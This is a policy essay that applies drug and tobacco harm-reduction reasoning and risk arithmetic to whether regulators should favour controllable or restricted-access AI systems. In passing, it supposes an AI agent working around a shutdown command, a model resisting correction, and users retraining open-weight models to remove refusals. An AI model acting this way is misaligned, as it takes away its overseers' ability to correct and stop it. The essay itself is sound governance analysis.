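# Should regulators promote safer but still risky AI systems over riskier ones?

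## What harm reduction is, and what it would mean for AI

Harm reduction is policy that lowers the damage a risky activity does without requiring people to stop. The term comes from drug policy. In *What is Harm Reduction?*, a statement of its aims, the campaigning organisation Harm Reduction International defines it as work to minimise the health, social and legal harms of drugs and drug laws, with help available whether or not a person stops using drugs. The Canadian research site Homeless Hub says it is for people "unable or unwilling to stop".

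Needle exchange is the standard example of harm reduction. A person who injects heroin hands in a used needle and gets a sterile one. The heroin is as dangerous as before, but the sterile needle doesn't carry HIV or hepatitis from a previous user. Amsterdam set up one of the first programmes in 1984, during a hepatitis B outbreak and under pressure from a drug users' association called the Junkies' Union, according to *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic*.

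In methadone treatment, a clinic gives the patient a measured dose of methadone, a long-acting opioid usually taken by mouth. The patient stays dependent on an opioid but no longer needs to inject street heroin of unknown strength. *Methadone maintenance*, a comparison of programmes in Hong Kong and mainland China, recounts that doctors introduced the treatment more than half a century ago, but that it came to be called harm reduction only in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who inject drugs. The idea of harm reduction goes back at least to 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin.

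A needle exchange makes injecting drugs less dangerous, while methadone replaces a riskier product with a safer one. Methadone therefore depends on displacement, meaning that people use the safer product instead of the riskier one, not in addition to it. A patient who takes methadone but keeps injecting as before gains little.

Prohibition aims to stop drug use itself. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (Hawk, Coulter and colleagues, 2017) contrasts harm reduction with a moral model, which treats drug use as wrong and therefore illegal, and with an older medical model, which counts any illicit use as abuse. According to *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice*, a study of street outreach workers, Dutch officials began moving away from strict enforcement in the 1970s, when they realized that enforcement was itself doing social damage.

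*E-Cigarettes and the Comparative Politics of Harm Reduction* (Berridge, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) sets out a serious argument made by American opponents of needle exchange. They argued that handing out needles made drug use seem acceptable. If that led more people to start, or fewer to stop, total harm could rise even while each injection became safer. For needles, the evidence went against them. Hawk and colleagues, who support harm reduction, cite a systematic review that found exchanges cost-effective in reducing HIV transmission, and research in which supervised injection sites raised enrolment in detoxification without adding to public disorder. But the outcome depends on how much use increases and how much safer each use becomes, so a good result for needles does not settle the question for a product that is pleasant to use and that a company wants to sell.

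Harm reduction also differs from ordinary safety regulation, though the line between them is blurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a review of how the state might govern the most capable AI systems, cites seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as cases where safety rules supported both innovation and public trust. Governments require seat belts without wanting to end driving, and every new car must have them to be sold. This is an absolute standard, under which a product must be safe enough in itself, whatever else is on the market. Methadone is instead judged against heroin. A doctor prescribes it because the patient would otherwise be injecting heroin, and would never suggest it to someone who uses no opioids.

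That last test, whether one would recommend the product to a person not already taking the larger risk, separates most cases but not all. In *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy*, Single (1996) counts as harm reduction a pub glass that breaks into fine particles instead of sharp pieces, so that fights cause less injury. A person can want such a glass without regarding drinking as a lesser evil.

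### Why tobacco became the main test

In 1976 the psychiatrist Michael Russell wrote that "people smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar", a line that *Why Don't More Smokers Switch to Using E-Cigarettes* calls one of the most quoted in tobacco control. Nicotine causes most of the dependence, but most of the damage comes from tar particles, carbon monoxide and other products of burning tobacco. A device that delivers nicotine without burning anything might therefore satisfy smokers' dependence with much less harm. *Risk Perceptions of Low Nicotine Cigarettes and Alternative Nicotine Products* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration built its 2017 tobacco framework on this idea, with a continuum of harm that runs from nicotine gum and patches, the least harmful, to burned cigarettes, the most harmful. A product's position on this scale is its relative risk, meaning how harmful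 it is compared with another product that people use for the same purpose.

The separation is imperfect. The Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024) concludes that nicotine itself poses little risk to health, but acknowledges that measuring the effects of long-term use without tobacco will take several decades. Glantz, a long-standing critic of e-cigarettes, objects in *Why does the Royal College of Physicians report on ecigs* (2024) that the College based its view of nicotine on a small fraction of the available research.

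There was also a bad precedent in the "safer cigarette", with filters and less tar and nicotine, that British doctors and tobacco companies looked for together in the 1970s. Smokers responded by smoking more, and could end up taking in more tar than before. Russell was among the first outside the industry to see that they were adjusting their intake to keep their nicotine level steady. As late as 1981, the US Surgeon General still advised smokers who could not quit to switch to low-tar brands. Court cases then showed that the industry had lied for decades about the dangers and had manipulated nicotine levels to keep people addicted. Berridge and colleagues trace much of the later hostility to e-cigarettes, which reached the market between 2003 and 2008, to this history of health officials endorsing a "safer" product that was not safer. Britain went on to welcome e-cigarettes, while Australia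 restricted them to prescription, and both cited the evidence.

### Models, weights and access

*AI Governance* (Schmit and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI system" to mean a machine-based system that pursues set objectives, more or less independently, by producing outputs such as predictions, decisions and recommendations. A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large mathematical function. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters, often many billions of them, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

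Developers release models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Users can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it because the copies are on other people's machines. With restricted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users, sometimes only vetted ones, send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model.

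An agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each step. A controllable system is one that people can observe, correct and stop in practice. A shutdown command alone does not make a system controllable, since it is of little use if nobody notices the problem in time or if the agent works around it.

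Restricted access, which gives a developer power over users, is different from controllability, which gives people power over the system. An open-weight model may do exactly what its owner tells it while nobody else can control it, and a model that never leaves the developer's servers may still resist correction. A regulator who wants "safer AI" could therefore want either one. Favouring a more controllable model resembles providing methadone, because it replaces the product, while favouring restricted access to the same model resembles needle exchange, because it changes the conditions of use.

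Part of the case for harm reduction does not carry over to AI. The six principles that Hawk and colleagues drew from interviews at an American HIV clinic include pragmatism, incrementalism and autonomy. The first two apply to AI as well, since perfect behaviour is out of reach and any improvement counts. But a patient's right to make a harmful choice about his or her own body does not justify a company's choice of a system that may harm people who never agreed to it. Berridge and colleagues describe how a similar concern changed tobacco policy. Research from 1981 onwards on lung cancer in the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers led people to see smoking as a risk to others, not just to the smoker, and gave campaigners grounds for much tighter restrictions. AI already poses risks to others, so the argument for safer AI has to rest on reducing total harm, and respect for the user's choice adds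 little to it.

### Tolerating, permitting, promoting

A regulator can take up three stances towards a product that is safer than its rival and still risky.

The weakest option is to tolerate the safer product. It stays legal, or the authorities decline to act against it, but the state does nothing to spread it. *Open drug scenes*, a comparison of five European cities, reports that Amsterdam tolerated drug use in this way, though it treated professional dealing as a crime. For AI, toleration would mean that a developer could release a safer system without breaking any rule, but could expect no help from the state for doing so.

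A regulator goes further by permitting the safer product on easier terms than the riskier one. The Royal College of Physicians reports that Britain taxes nicotine products broadly in line with their likely harm. Value added tax is 5 per cent on medicines approved to help people stop smoking and the standard 20 per cent on e-cigarettes. Similarly, an AI regulator might require fewer tests before release if access to a model stays restricted, or less reporting from a developer who can show that its agents stop when told to.

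Promotion is the strongest stance, in which the state itself tries to get people to use the product. Amsterdam's health service used buses to bring methadone to users and handed it out in police stations, and English health policy has encouraged smokers to switch to e-cigarettes. A government could promote an AI system by subsidizing it, buying it or officially recommending it to businesses.

These stances require different amounts of evidence. To tolerate a system, a regulator need only believe that a ban would do no good, or would do more harm than the system does. To offer safer systems easier terms, the regulator also needs a reliable way to tell them from riskier ones, or developers will claim those terms for systems that aren't safer. Promoting a system requires still more evidence, because the state then shares responsibility for every additional user, including those who would otherwise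 have used no AI system at all.

A government can also favour the riskier product without meaning to. The Royal College of Physicians points out that the countries that have banned vapes still allow the general sale of burned tobacco, which is far more harmful. An AI law would have a similar effect if it put heavy duties on supervised services and none on freely downloadable models.

Suppose a more controllable AI system, or a more restricted way of deploying one, still carries serious risk, but many people will otherwise use something riskier. Should a regulator tolerate the safer option, permit it on easier terms, or promote it? Someone can consistently accept one of these policies and reject the next.

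### Ideas that sound similar

Writers on AI already use the phrase "harm reduction", but mostly to mean other things. Gonzalez and Gonzalez, writing for financial risk managers, apply it to nearly every safeguard, from data protection to user education, so in their usage it means little more than being careful.

Schmit and colleagues start from the axiom that a pragmatic measure which reduces harm may be better than an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. For them, the ideal measure is a statute with penalties, and the obstacle is the "pacing problem". AI changes faster than legislatures do, so a legal definition may be out of date soon after it passes. They conclude that governments should probably begin with soft law, meaning standards that are often voluntary and that an industry can revise quickly. They concede that soft law is weak on enforcement, and suggest that regulators compensate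 by granting leniency or exemptions to firms that meet the standards. Their proposal concerns which kind of regulation to use and doesn't address whether one AI system deserves better treatment than another, but a regulator could adapt the idea of leniency to permit safer systems on easier terms.

A separate legal argument would give chatbots a duty like a pharmacist's when they talk to people who use drugs. American courts have come to expect pharmacists to do more than fill prescriptions. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), for instance, the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a duty to warn where the pharmacy already had the customer's allergy on file. Under a similar duty, a chatbot would refuse to suggest a dose for a dangerous combination of drugs, but would still explain the danger and direct the person to emergency help. The reason given is that a flat refusal sends people to internet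 forums and friends. This is plausible, but no published study has measured where people go after a chatbot turns them away. The risky activity here is drug taking, and the chatbot plays the role of the needle exchange. The argument therefore concerns how a given system should answer, and leaves open which systems a regulator should favour.

Differential technology development comes much closer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) worked it out as an approach to policy. The order in which technologies arrive affects how dangerous they are, so governments and funders may do well to delay those that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al.,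 2024), keeps the substance but changes the name.

*Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as when carbon capture is added to a coal plant. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one unmodified and protects people from it. A substitute serves the same purpose at less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels. E-cigarettes are substitutes if they are much less harmful than cigarettes and smokers switch to them. A controllable AI system that does the work of a less controllable one would also be a substitute.

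Sandberg also shares harm reduction's doubts about prohibition. He reviews past bans, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none was completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when one body both decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when the technology is easy to copy and many people want it badly. AI has features of both groups, because training the largest models requires highly visible data centres, but people can copy the finished weights by downloading them.

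Differential technology development still differs from harm reduction. It is mainly about what to invent first, and it usually works through research funding and the timing of innovation, though the 2022 working paper holds that it can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. It also allows for slowing the dangerous technology down, which harm reduction does not require. Sandberg warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed, and AI is one of these. A funder can accept some of that uncertainty, because a safety technique that turns out to be unnecessary has cost only money. But a regulator who promotes a risky system because it will replace a worse one exposes more people to the risk, and so needs some estimate of how many of them would have used the worse one.

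## The argument for promoting the safer option, and its arithmetic

The case for promoting a product that is less harmful than its rival, but still harmful, has five premises:

1. Many people will go on using the riskier product whatever the regulator does.
2. The alternative is much less harmful.
3. The alternative displaces the riskier product.
4. It doesn't draw in so many new users, or lead so many people on to the riskier product, that the extra harm cancels the gain.
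5. Promoting it doesn't forfeit a better policy.

If all five are true, promotion lowers total harm and the regulator gives up nothing better in exchange.

*Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a National Academies report on tobacco, acknowledges that a policy aimed only at abstinence might reduce harm the most. If a ban would remove the riskier product, regulators should compare the safer product with no product at all, and the safer product carries more risk than that. For example, if a company would have shelved an unsupervised AI agent but instead deploys a supervised one because the government recommends it, the company has added risk.

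Regulators and doctors have often been wrong about which product is safer. Heroin first went on sale as a safe, non-addictive alternative to morphine, and OxyContin as a less addictive alternative to older opioid painkillers, as Cawley and Dragone (2023) note in *Harm Reduction*, an economic model of when such products improve health. If the new product is little or no safer, each person who switches gains little or nothing, while each new user suffers nearly the full harm of the old product.

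A safer product can also spread widely without displacing a riskier one. The National Academies describe a study of Seattle schools that provided condoms in baskets and vending machines. Students took many of them, but neither sexual activity nor condom use increased, perhaps because the free condoms replaced ones they would have got elsewhere. Sales or downloads of a safer AI system would be equally poor evidence that it had displaced a riskier one. A bank might give its call centre a closely supervised model and keep its unsupervised trading agents running, which would add the supervised model's risk to the existing risk.

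Opponents' most common objection is new use. The National Academies list three ways a less harmful product can increase the number of users: people who would not have started do so, people who would have stopped continue, and people who had stopped relapse. Some tobacco researchers have concluded that harm reduction is acceptable only if it doesn't increase tobacco use at all. Phillips (2009) replies in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* that this test would also forbid a cure for lung cancer, since a cure would make smoking less dangerous and so more attractive. Phillips is a combative advocate of harm reduction, but the reply is sound. A regulator has to compare the harm from new use with the gain from the policy.

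The last premise is about politics as much as health. The California Tobacco Control Program's *Nicotine Maintenance and Its Role in Comprehensive Tobacco Control Programs* calls harm reduction a "serious threat" to efforts to reduce deaths from tobacco, and warns that the industry was already using the idea in its marketing. *Harm reduction and decriminalization in the United States* (1996) makes a similar complaint about needle exchange and medical marijuana, an attractive compromise that in its view "carries a high price" by weakening the wider policy against drugs. But Phillips argues that people also die while waiting for a better policy, because smokers go on smoking. The answer depends on how likely the better policy is and how soon it would come. Similarly, a government that subsidizes supervised AI agents may create an industry with good reason to oppose any later limit on agents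 in general. That opposition would do harm only if such a limit was otherwise achievable.

The argument also assumes that policies should be judged by their consequences. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, test this assumption with an imaginary drug called Rhapsodol. It gives half an hour of pleasant visions, at most once a day, works only while the user keeps still, and has no lasting effects. Someone who would still ban Rhapsodol has an objection to drugs that reducing harm cannot remove. MacCoun and Martin think few people hold this view in its pure form, because most people who call drug use immoral also point to its effects. With AI, the objection is more likely to be that the people put at risk never consented, which would still be true if total harm were lower.

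### Average harm and total harm

As the opponents of needle exchange argued, making each use safer doesn't guarantee less harm overall. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, treats reducing the average harm of each use and reducing total harm as separate aims of drug policy. MacCoun and Martin later called them "micro" and "macro" harm reduction, and connected them with a formula:

Total harm = average harm per use × number of users × amount each person uses

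An older, simpler version of this arithmetic comes from a working group on American drug policy, which Marlatt quotes in *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*. The group defined total harm as total use times average harm per unit of use, and complained that policy had concentrated on use and neglected the harm of each unit.

Suppose 100 people each use a product ten times a month, and each use does one unit of harm, for a total of 1,000 units a month. A safer version halves the harm per use, so the total falls to 500 if nothing else changes. But if use triples, the total rises to 1,500, which is 50% more than with the original product.

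The reverse also happens. According to Phillips, Sweden has some of the highest tobacco use in Europe but the lowest rates of tobacco-related disease in the Western world, and far fewer people smoke there than elsewhere in the West because so many use oral tobacco instead. This is a success if the goal is to reduce disease, but a failure if the goal is to end tobacco use.

Lowering one part of the formula can raise another. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) uses this to explain the complaint that harm reduction "sends the wrong message", which is partly a prediction that safer use will lead to more use. The article adds that some of the opposition is symbolic and would remain whatever the evidence about use.

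Cars are the best-studied case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk, or using a thing more, because it has become safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers of safer cars drove so much less carefully that the benefit disappeared. According to the National Academies, later research refuted this. Drivers of safer cars did speed more, but deaths still fell. One study found that air bags reduced fatalities by 13.8 to 26.1 per cent, but that deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car increased. So risk compensation reduced the gain and shifted some of the danger to people who had not chosen it. That shift is the more worrying effect for AI, because many of the people at risk are not users.

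An average can also hide how unevenly harm is spread across users. MacCoun and Martin point out that most drug users consume little, while a small number consume a great deal and suffer or cause most of the damage. This is why harm from cocaine stayed high in the United States even as the number of users fell. If a safer product appeals only to light users, many people can switch to it while total harm falls very little.

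For AI, someone has to decide what counts as a use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) traces harm through four steps: a developer builds a system, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has further effects. A use could be one request to a chatbot or one task given to an agent. Its average harm is the chance that it leads to a harmful event, multiplied by the damage that would follow. A supervised system may reduce the chance, for instance by refusing to help someone break into a computer network. It may also limit the damage, because someone notices the harm and stops it. But a calculation per use leaves out harm that arises during development, before anyone uses the system.

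### How much new use would cancel the gain

If everyone switches to a new product that does a fraction r of the harm of the old one, total harm stays the same when use grows to 1/r times its former level. Tobacco researchers call this balance the risk/use equilibrium. Public health improves only if use stays below that level. Use would have to grow twentyfold to cancel the advantage of a product with 5 per cent of the harm (r = 0.05), but would only have to double for a product with half the harm.

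Phillips restates this as the number of new users who would cancel the benefit from one smoker who switches. If the safer product has a fraction r of the harm of smoking, the switch reduces harm by 1 − r and each new user adds r, so the break-even number is (1 − r)/r. That is 99 new users at 1 per cent of the harm, and 19 at 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of a population switched to a product with 5 per cent of the harm, total risk would rise only if more than 19 per cent of the population took it up having used neither product before. Phillips considers this practically impossible.

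That conclusion holds only if the new users stay with the safer product. Suppose 5 per cent of them go on to smoke. The break-even number then falls from 19 to about 10 at r = 0.05, and from 99 to about 17 at r = 0.01. Even if the safer product were harmless, 20 new users per switcher would cancel the gain, because one of the 20 would end up smoking. The safer the product itself is, the more the result depends on whether it leads people to something worse.

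### The net change in harm

A fuller calculation has to include people who would have stopped altogether. Set the harm to one person from the riskier product at 1, from the safer product at r, and from using neither at 0. Promotion then affects three groups:

- s people switch from the riskier product. Each goes from 1 to r, a change of −(1 − r).
- q people would have quit everything but use the safer product instead. Each goes from 0 to r.
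- n people would have used neither product and take up the safer one. A share g of them go on to the riskier product and end at 1, while the rest stay at r.

Adding these up gives:

Net change in harm = −s(1 − r) + qr + n[(1 − g)r + g]

A negative result means promotion has reduced harm. Someone who vapes but would otherwise have started smoking counts as a switcher, because the safer product displaced smoking.

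Suppose that 100 people switch to the safer product, 20 of whom would otherwise have quit entirely, and that it attracts 200 new users, 5 per cent of whom go on to the riskier product. These numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Change at r = 0.05 | Change at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who switch | −95 | −50 |
| 20 who would have quit | +1 | +10 |
| 190 new users who stay with the safer product | +9.5 | +95 |
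| 10 new users who go on to the riskier one | +10 | +10 |
| Net change | about −75 | +65 |

Behaviour is the same in both columns, but the policy clearly succeeds at r = 0.05 and clearly fails at r = 0.5. It breaks even at about r = 0.29. A product that is only somewhat safer can therefore do net harm even when every user who switches benefits.

At r = 0.05, the share of new users who go on to the riskier product could rise from 5 to about 44 per cent before the policy's gain disappeared. The gain would also disappear if only about 22 people switched instead of 100. That could happen even if nothing went wrong with the product, because a regulator had overestimated how many people wanted it.

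The 20 people who would have quit hardly affect the result at r = 0.05, although opponents of tobacco harm reduction often stress them. Phillips calculates that if the alternative carries 1 per cent of the risk of smoking, switching is the worse choice only for smokers who would otherwise quit within about a month. The calculation mixes two groups, because its daily risk of smoking applies only to smokers whom smoking will kill, while its risk for the alternative is an average over all users. Using the same group for both gives about three months, since the roughly 9,000 more days of use that Phillips assumes would carry the same risk as 90 days of smoking. This still supports the main point, because few smokers can count on quitting for good that soon. At r = 0.5, the same reasoning gives more than twelve years.

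The results of published vaping models depend heavily on their inputs. Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, estimated that e-cigarette use in the United States in 2014 would lead to the loss of about 1.5 million years of life, even assuming that vaping was 95 per cent less harmful than smoking. In their model, only 2,070 more people quit smoking long term because of vaping, with a margin of error that included zero, while 168,000 young people became daily smokers because of it. Those 168,000 were less than 5 per cent of the 3.64 million young non-smokers who had tried vaping, about the same share as in the table above. The result differs so much from the table's because almost nobody switched from smoking to vaping. It also barely changed when they assumed that vaping was only half as harmful as smoking, since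 they applied that figure only to the few who quit.

The University of Michigan's *Vaping's potential to benefit public health exceeds its risks* reports the opposite result. In Kenneth Warner and David Mendez's main scenario, vaping saves nearly 3.3 million years of life by 2070. Smokers who quit gain more than 3.5 million years, while 260,000 are lost because vaping leads some young people to smoke.

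The main disagreement is over whether vaping helps smokers to quit. Soneji and colleagues based their number of quitters on a pooled analysis in which smokers who vaped were slightly less likely to quit than those who didn't. *Scoping of Policy Impacts for Regulating E-cigarettes (SPIRE)* (Squires, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence for modelling British policy, describes vapes as an effective aid to quitting, which makes that very low number hard to defend. Researchers also dispute whether vaping causes young people to smoke, so the figure of 168,000 may be too high. But Squires and colleagues don't treat it as settled that vaping does more good than harm. Some of the models they reviewed predicted net benefit and others net harm, and models that included people as young as 12 or 15 predicted net harm more often.

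The formula leaves out several things that these models try to include. Shahab (2024) says in *Modeling the Impact of Vaping* that researchers need separate estimates for people who both vape and smoke, whom the formula must count as either switchers or smokers. This matters because, according to Squires and colleagues, daily vaping with occasional smoking reduces exposure to harmful substances, while daily smoking with occasional vaping doesn't. Someone who switches after thirty years of smoking also keeps some of the damage, so the true gain is smaller than 1 − r. Vaping may also change how acceptable smoking seems to people who never vape.

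The formula also takes the number of switchers and new users as given, while Cawley and Dragone try to explain them. In their model, people choose how much of each product to use, knowing that use builds up both addiction and damage to health. Both products feed the same addiction, so using the safer one can make the riskier one more appealing. If the safer product is only mildly addictive, a smoker who takes it up smokes less and becomes healthier. If it is moderately addictive, the smoker smokes less but ends up in worse health, because the damage from the new product outweighs the benefit of smoking less. If it is highly addictive, the smoker smokes more, and someone who used neither product may start using both. The more closely the safer product substitutes for smoking, the more addictive it can be and still do good. The model also implies that smoking may rise at first even where it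 later falls, so a policy that works could look like a failure in an early evaluation.

AI fits this model only loosely, because companies don't become addicted. But once a company has reorganised its work around supervised agents, it might have more use for a more powerful, less controllable agent.

### Why catastrophic risk needs different arithmetic

The formula works for harms that come in many separate cases, such as lung cancer, or fraud and bad medical advice involving AI. A regulator can add up the cases. A catastrophe that affects everyone may happen only once, so the relevant figure is the chance that any system causes it. A smoker who switches to a safer product also gets most of the benefit personally, whereas a company that switches to a safer AI system is still exposed to the systems everyone else uses.

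Suppose, again for illustration, that ten AI systems each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so a failure in one system makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of the ten causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent.

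If nine of the systems become ten times safer, each has a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent. The total falls to 1.9 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the one system that didn't change. Even if the nine became perfectly safe, the total would still be 1 per cent. Once most users have switched, further improvements to the safer systems barely reduce the total, so the regulator has to deal with the remaining risky one.

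For a single year, the result resembles tobacco. If nine smokers out of ten switched to a product with a tenth of the harm, total harm would also fall by about four fifths. The harm from smoking over fifty years would fall by the same proportion. But an irreversible catastrophe has to happen only once, so the chance of one over fifty years falls by much less. At 9.6 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is over 99 per cent. At 1.9 per cent a year, it is still 61 per cent, a lifetime risk that few people would accept.

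Growth in use can also cancel the improvement. Suppose people respond to the nine safer systems by using them ten times as much, and every additional use carries a small, independent chance of catastrophe. Each of the nine then has a yearly risk of about 1 per cent again, and the total returns to about 9.5 per cent, even though the average risk of each use has fallen by almost nine tenths. Tenfold growth is hard to imagine for cigarettes, because a smoker has only so many hours in the day, but a company with enough computing power can run ten times as many copies of an agent. Whether better safety causes such growth in AI use is an empirical question.

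All these figures assume that the systems fail independently, which may well be false. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may share a flaw, and one attacker might exploit it in all of them. In the extreme case, the same event would make all ten fail together, and their combined risk would be 1 per cent a year rather than 9.6. Making nine of them safer would then achieve nothing, because the tenth would still cause a catastrophe in 1 per cent of years. The more closely failures are linked, the smaller the total risk from ten equally risky systems, and the less a regulator gains by making only some of them safer.

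The total risk also depends on how the systems affect one another. If the nine safer systems help people detect and stop a failure in the tenth, the total could fall well below 1.9 per cent, and promoting them would do good even if they didn't displace riskier ones. If systems that are fairly safe alone become dangerous when they interact, the total could be higher. The effect of extra use also depends on whether the risk from each use is independent. If the danger comes from a flaw that would appear in the first few uses or never, using a system ten times as much raises the risk far less than tenfold.

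## How much safer e-cigarettes are than cigarettes

Most of the arithmetic above depends on r, the harm of the safer product as a fraction of the harm of the riskier one. When governments first had to decide what to do about e-cigarettes, nobody could measure r, because lung cancer takes decades to develop. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began following British doctors in 1951 to see how smoking affected their health, and as Berridge and colleagues recount, the final report appeared only in the 2000s. Researchers who wanted an estimate for e-cigarettes sooner had to ask experts to judge the harm, or measure the substances vaping leaves in the body.

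### The panel behind "95% less harmful"

The best-known estimate comes from a two-day workshop in London in July 2013. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how a panel of specialists in fields such as pharmacology, toxicology, psychiatry and law compared twelve nicotine products. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the psychopharmacologist David Nutt had founded, chose the panel.

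The panel scored each product on fourteen kinds of harm. Seven are harms to the user, including death, illness and dependence. The other seven are harms to other people, including crime, economic cost and injury (which includes harm from second-hand smoke). For each kind of harm, the worst product scored 100 and zero meant no harm, so a score of 50 meant half the harm of the worst product.

The panel then weighted each criterion by how much the gap between the best and worst products mattered. It judged, for example, that the gap in economic cost mattered 70 per cent as much as the largest gap in harm to users. Each product's total was the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights, so a score of 30 on a criterion with a tenth of the total weight added 3 points. Cigarettes scored 99.6 points in total, small cigars about two thirds of that, water pipes 14, the Swedish oral tobacco snus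 5, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine gum and patches about 2.

Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked hard evidence on most of the harms of most of the products. Where data were lacking, the panel reasoned from what it knew. It scored cigarettes low for direct poisoning because people rarely die of an overdose from smoking, and e-cigarettes higher because someone could get at the liquid nicotine in the cartridge.

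The overall score is not quite a relative risk, because some of the criteria for harm to others depend on how many people use a product. That is why small cigars scored so much lower than cigarettes, although the two were equally bad on the most important harms to the user. If most smokers switched to e-cigarettes, the e-cigarette's score for harm to others would rise even if the device did not change. Only the scores for harm to the user correspond to r. According to the panel's later defence of its work, the 95 per cent figure came from those scores.

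### Adoption, attack and defence

The figure became famous on 19 August 2015, when Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, issued a press release titled *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*. Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek, who led the evidence review for the agency, judged the existing estimate of 95 per cent still reasonable. They reasoned that most of the chemicals that cause smoking-related disease are absent from vapour and that the rest pose limited danger. In 2015, 22.1 per cent of people surveyed thought e-cigarettes at least as harmful as smoking, up from 8.1 per cent two years before. The agency publicised a simple number because it feared that this belief was stopping smokers from switching.

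Nine days later the *Lancet* criticized the figure in an editorial, *E-cigarettes*, which the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance (SEATCA) reprinted. The editorial said the review had left out the panel's caveats that the evidence was thin and that there was no formal criterion for choosing experts. It called the result an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for national advice. It also objected to the panel's interests. Riccardo Polosa, a member, had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor and was chief scientific adviser to an Italian anti-smoking league that had supported the study. The journal that published the study had added a note about another member, Karl Fagerström, who had connections with an e-cigarette company associated with British American Tobacco. O'Dowd (2015), in *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*, reported the editorial's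 verdict that the agency had "fallen short of its mission".

Martin McKee and Simon Capewell followed with a broader critique in the *BMJ* of the evidence on safety and quitting smoking. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Evidence underpinning e-cigarette recommendations questioned* (2015) summarises their critique. British health bodies replied in a *Joint statement from public health bodies*, on the Royal College of Physicians' website, that these concerns were not new.

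The panel responded in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016). It pointed out that evidence on cigarettes was abundant, and argued that the scarcity of serious harm among millions of vapers since 2006 was itself evidence. Its members had published more than 300 papers relevant to the harms of nicotine and tobacco. As for bias, a facilitator had made them justify their scores to one another, and the results barely changed when the panel varied the scores and weights. The main funder had assured them that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies.

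Some of this is persuasive. The *Lancet* went too far in treating the lack of a recruitment rule as a lack of expertise, and one biased member could hardly have produced the result alone. But seven years without many injuries is little evidence about cancer. Varying the scores shows how much the members' disagreements affect the result, but it cannot detect a mistake they all share. The number was an informed guess, and nothing known in 2013 could have shown whether 95 or 90 per cent was more accurate. The difference matters for policy because if e-cigarettes do 10 per cent of the harm of cigarettes rather than 5, it takes only 9 new users, rather than 19, to cancel the benefit of one smoker switching.

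The guess is also dated. *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*, from VCU News, describes an editorial in which Thomas Eissenberg and other researchers called the figure a "factoid" and argued that devices and liquids had changed too much since 2013 for it to still be valid. One such change is the spread of nicotine salts, which Squires and colleagues say deliver nicotine more effectively and so probably make vapes more addictive.

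### What biomarkers show

A biomarker of exposure is a substance in blood, urine or breath that shows what a person has taken in. The most useful one here is NNAL, which the body makes from NNK, a tobacco-specific substance that causes lung cancer. Researchers can compare NNAL levels in smokers, vapers and people who use neither, without waiting decades for disease to develop.

*Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes*, a 2018 report by the US National Academies, found conclusive evidence that switching completely from cigarettes to e-cigarettes reduces smokers' exposure to many toxic substances. It found no evidence on whether people who both smoke and vape have less long-term illness than people who only smoke. *Nicotine vaping in England* (2022), by McNeill and colleagues at King's College London, concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and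 medium term. It judged the estimate that vaping is 95 per cent less harmful than smoking to be still broadly accurate over those periods, but suggested that "a small fraction" might now be better wording.

Later work also finds a large reduction in exposure to carcinogens among people who switch fully, though estimates of its size vary. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing biomarkers of exposure to carcinogens*, pooled earlier studies and found NNAL 67.8 per cent lower in full switchers than in smokers, and NNN, another tobacco carcinogen, 76.5 per cent lower. The lead author works for Smoore, a manufacturer of vaping devices. *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain* (2026) reports larger falls in such markers, often 90 per cent or more. Timing may explain part of the gap, since NNAL takes weeks to leave the body and a short study will pick up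 some of what a person inhaled while still smoking.

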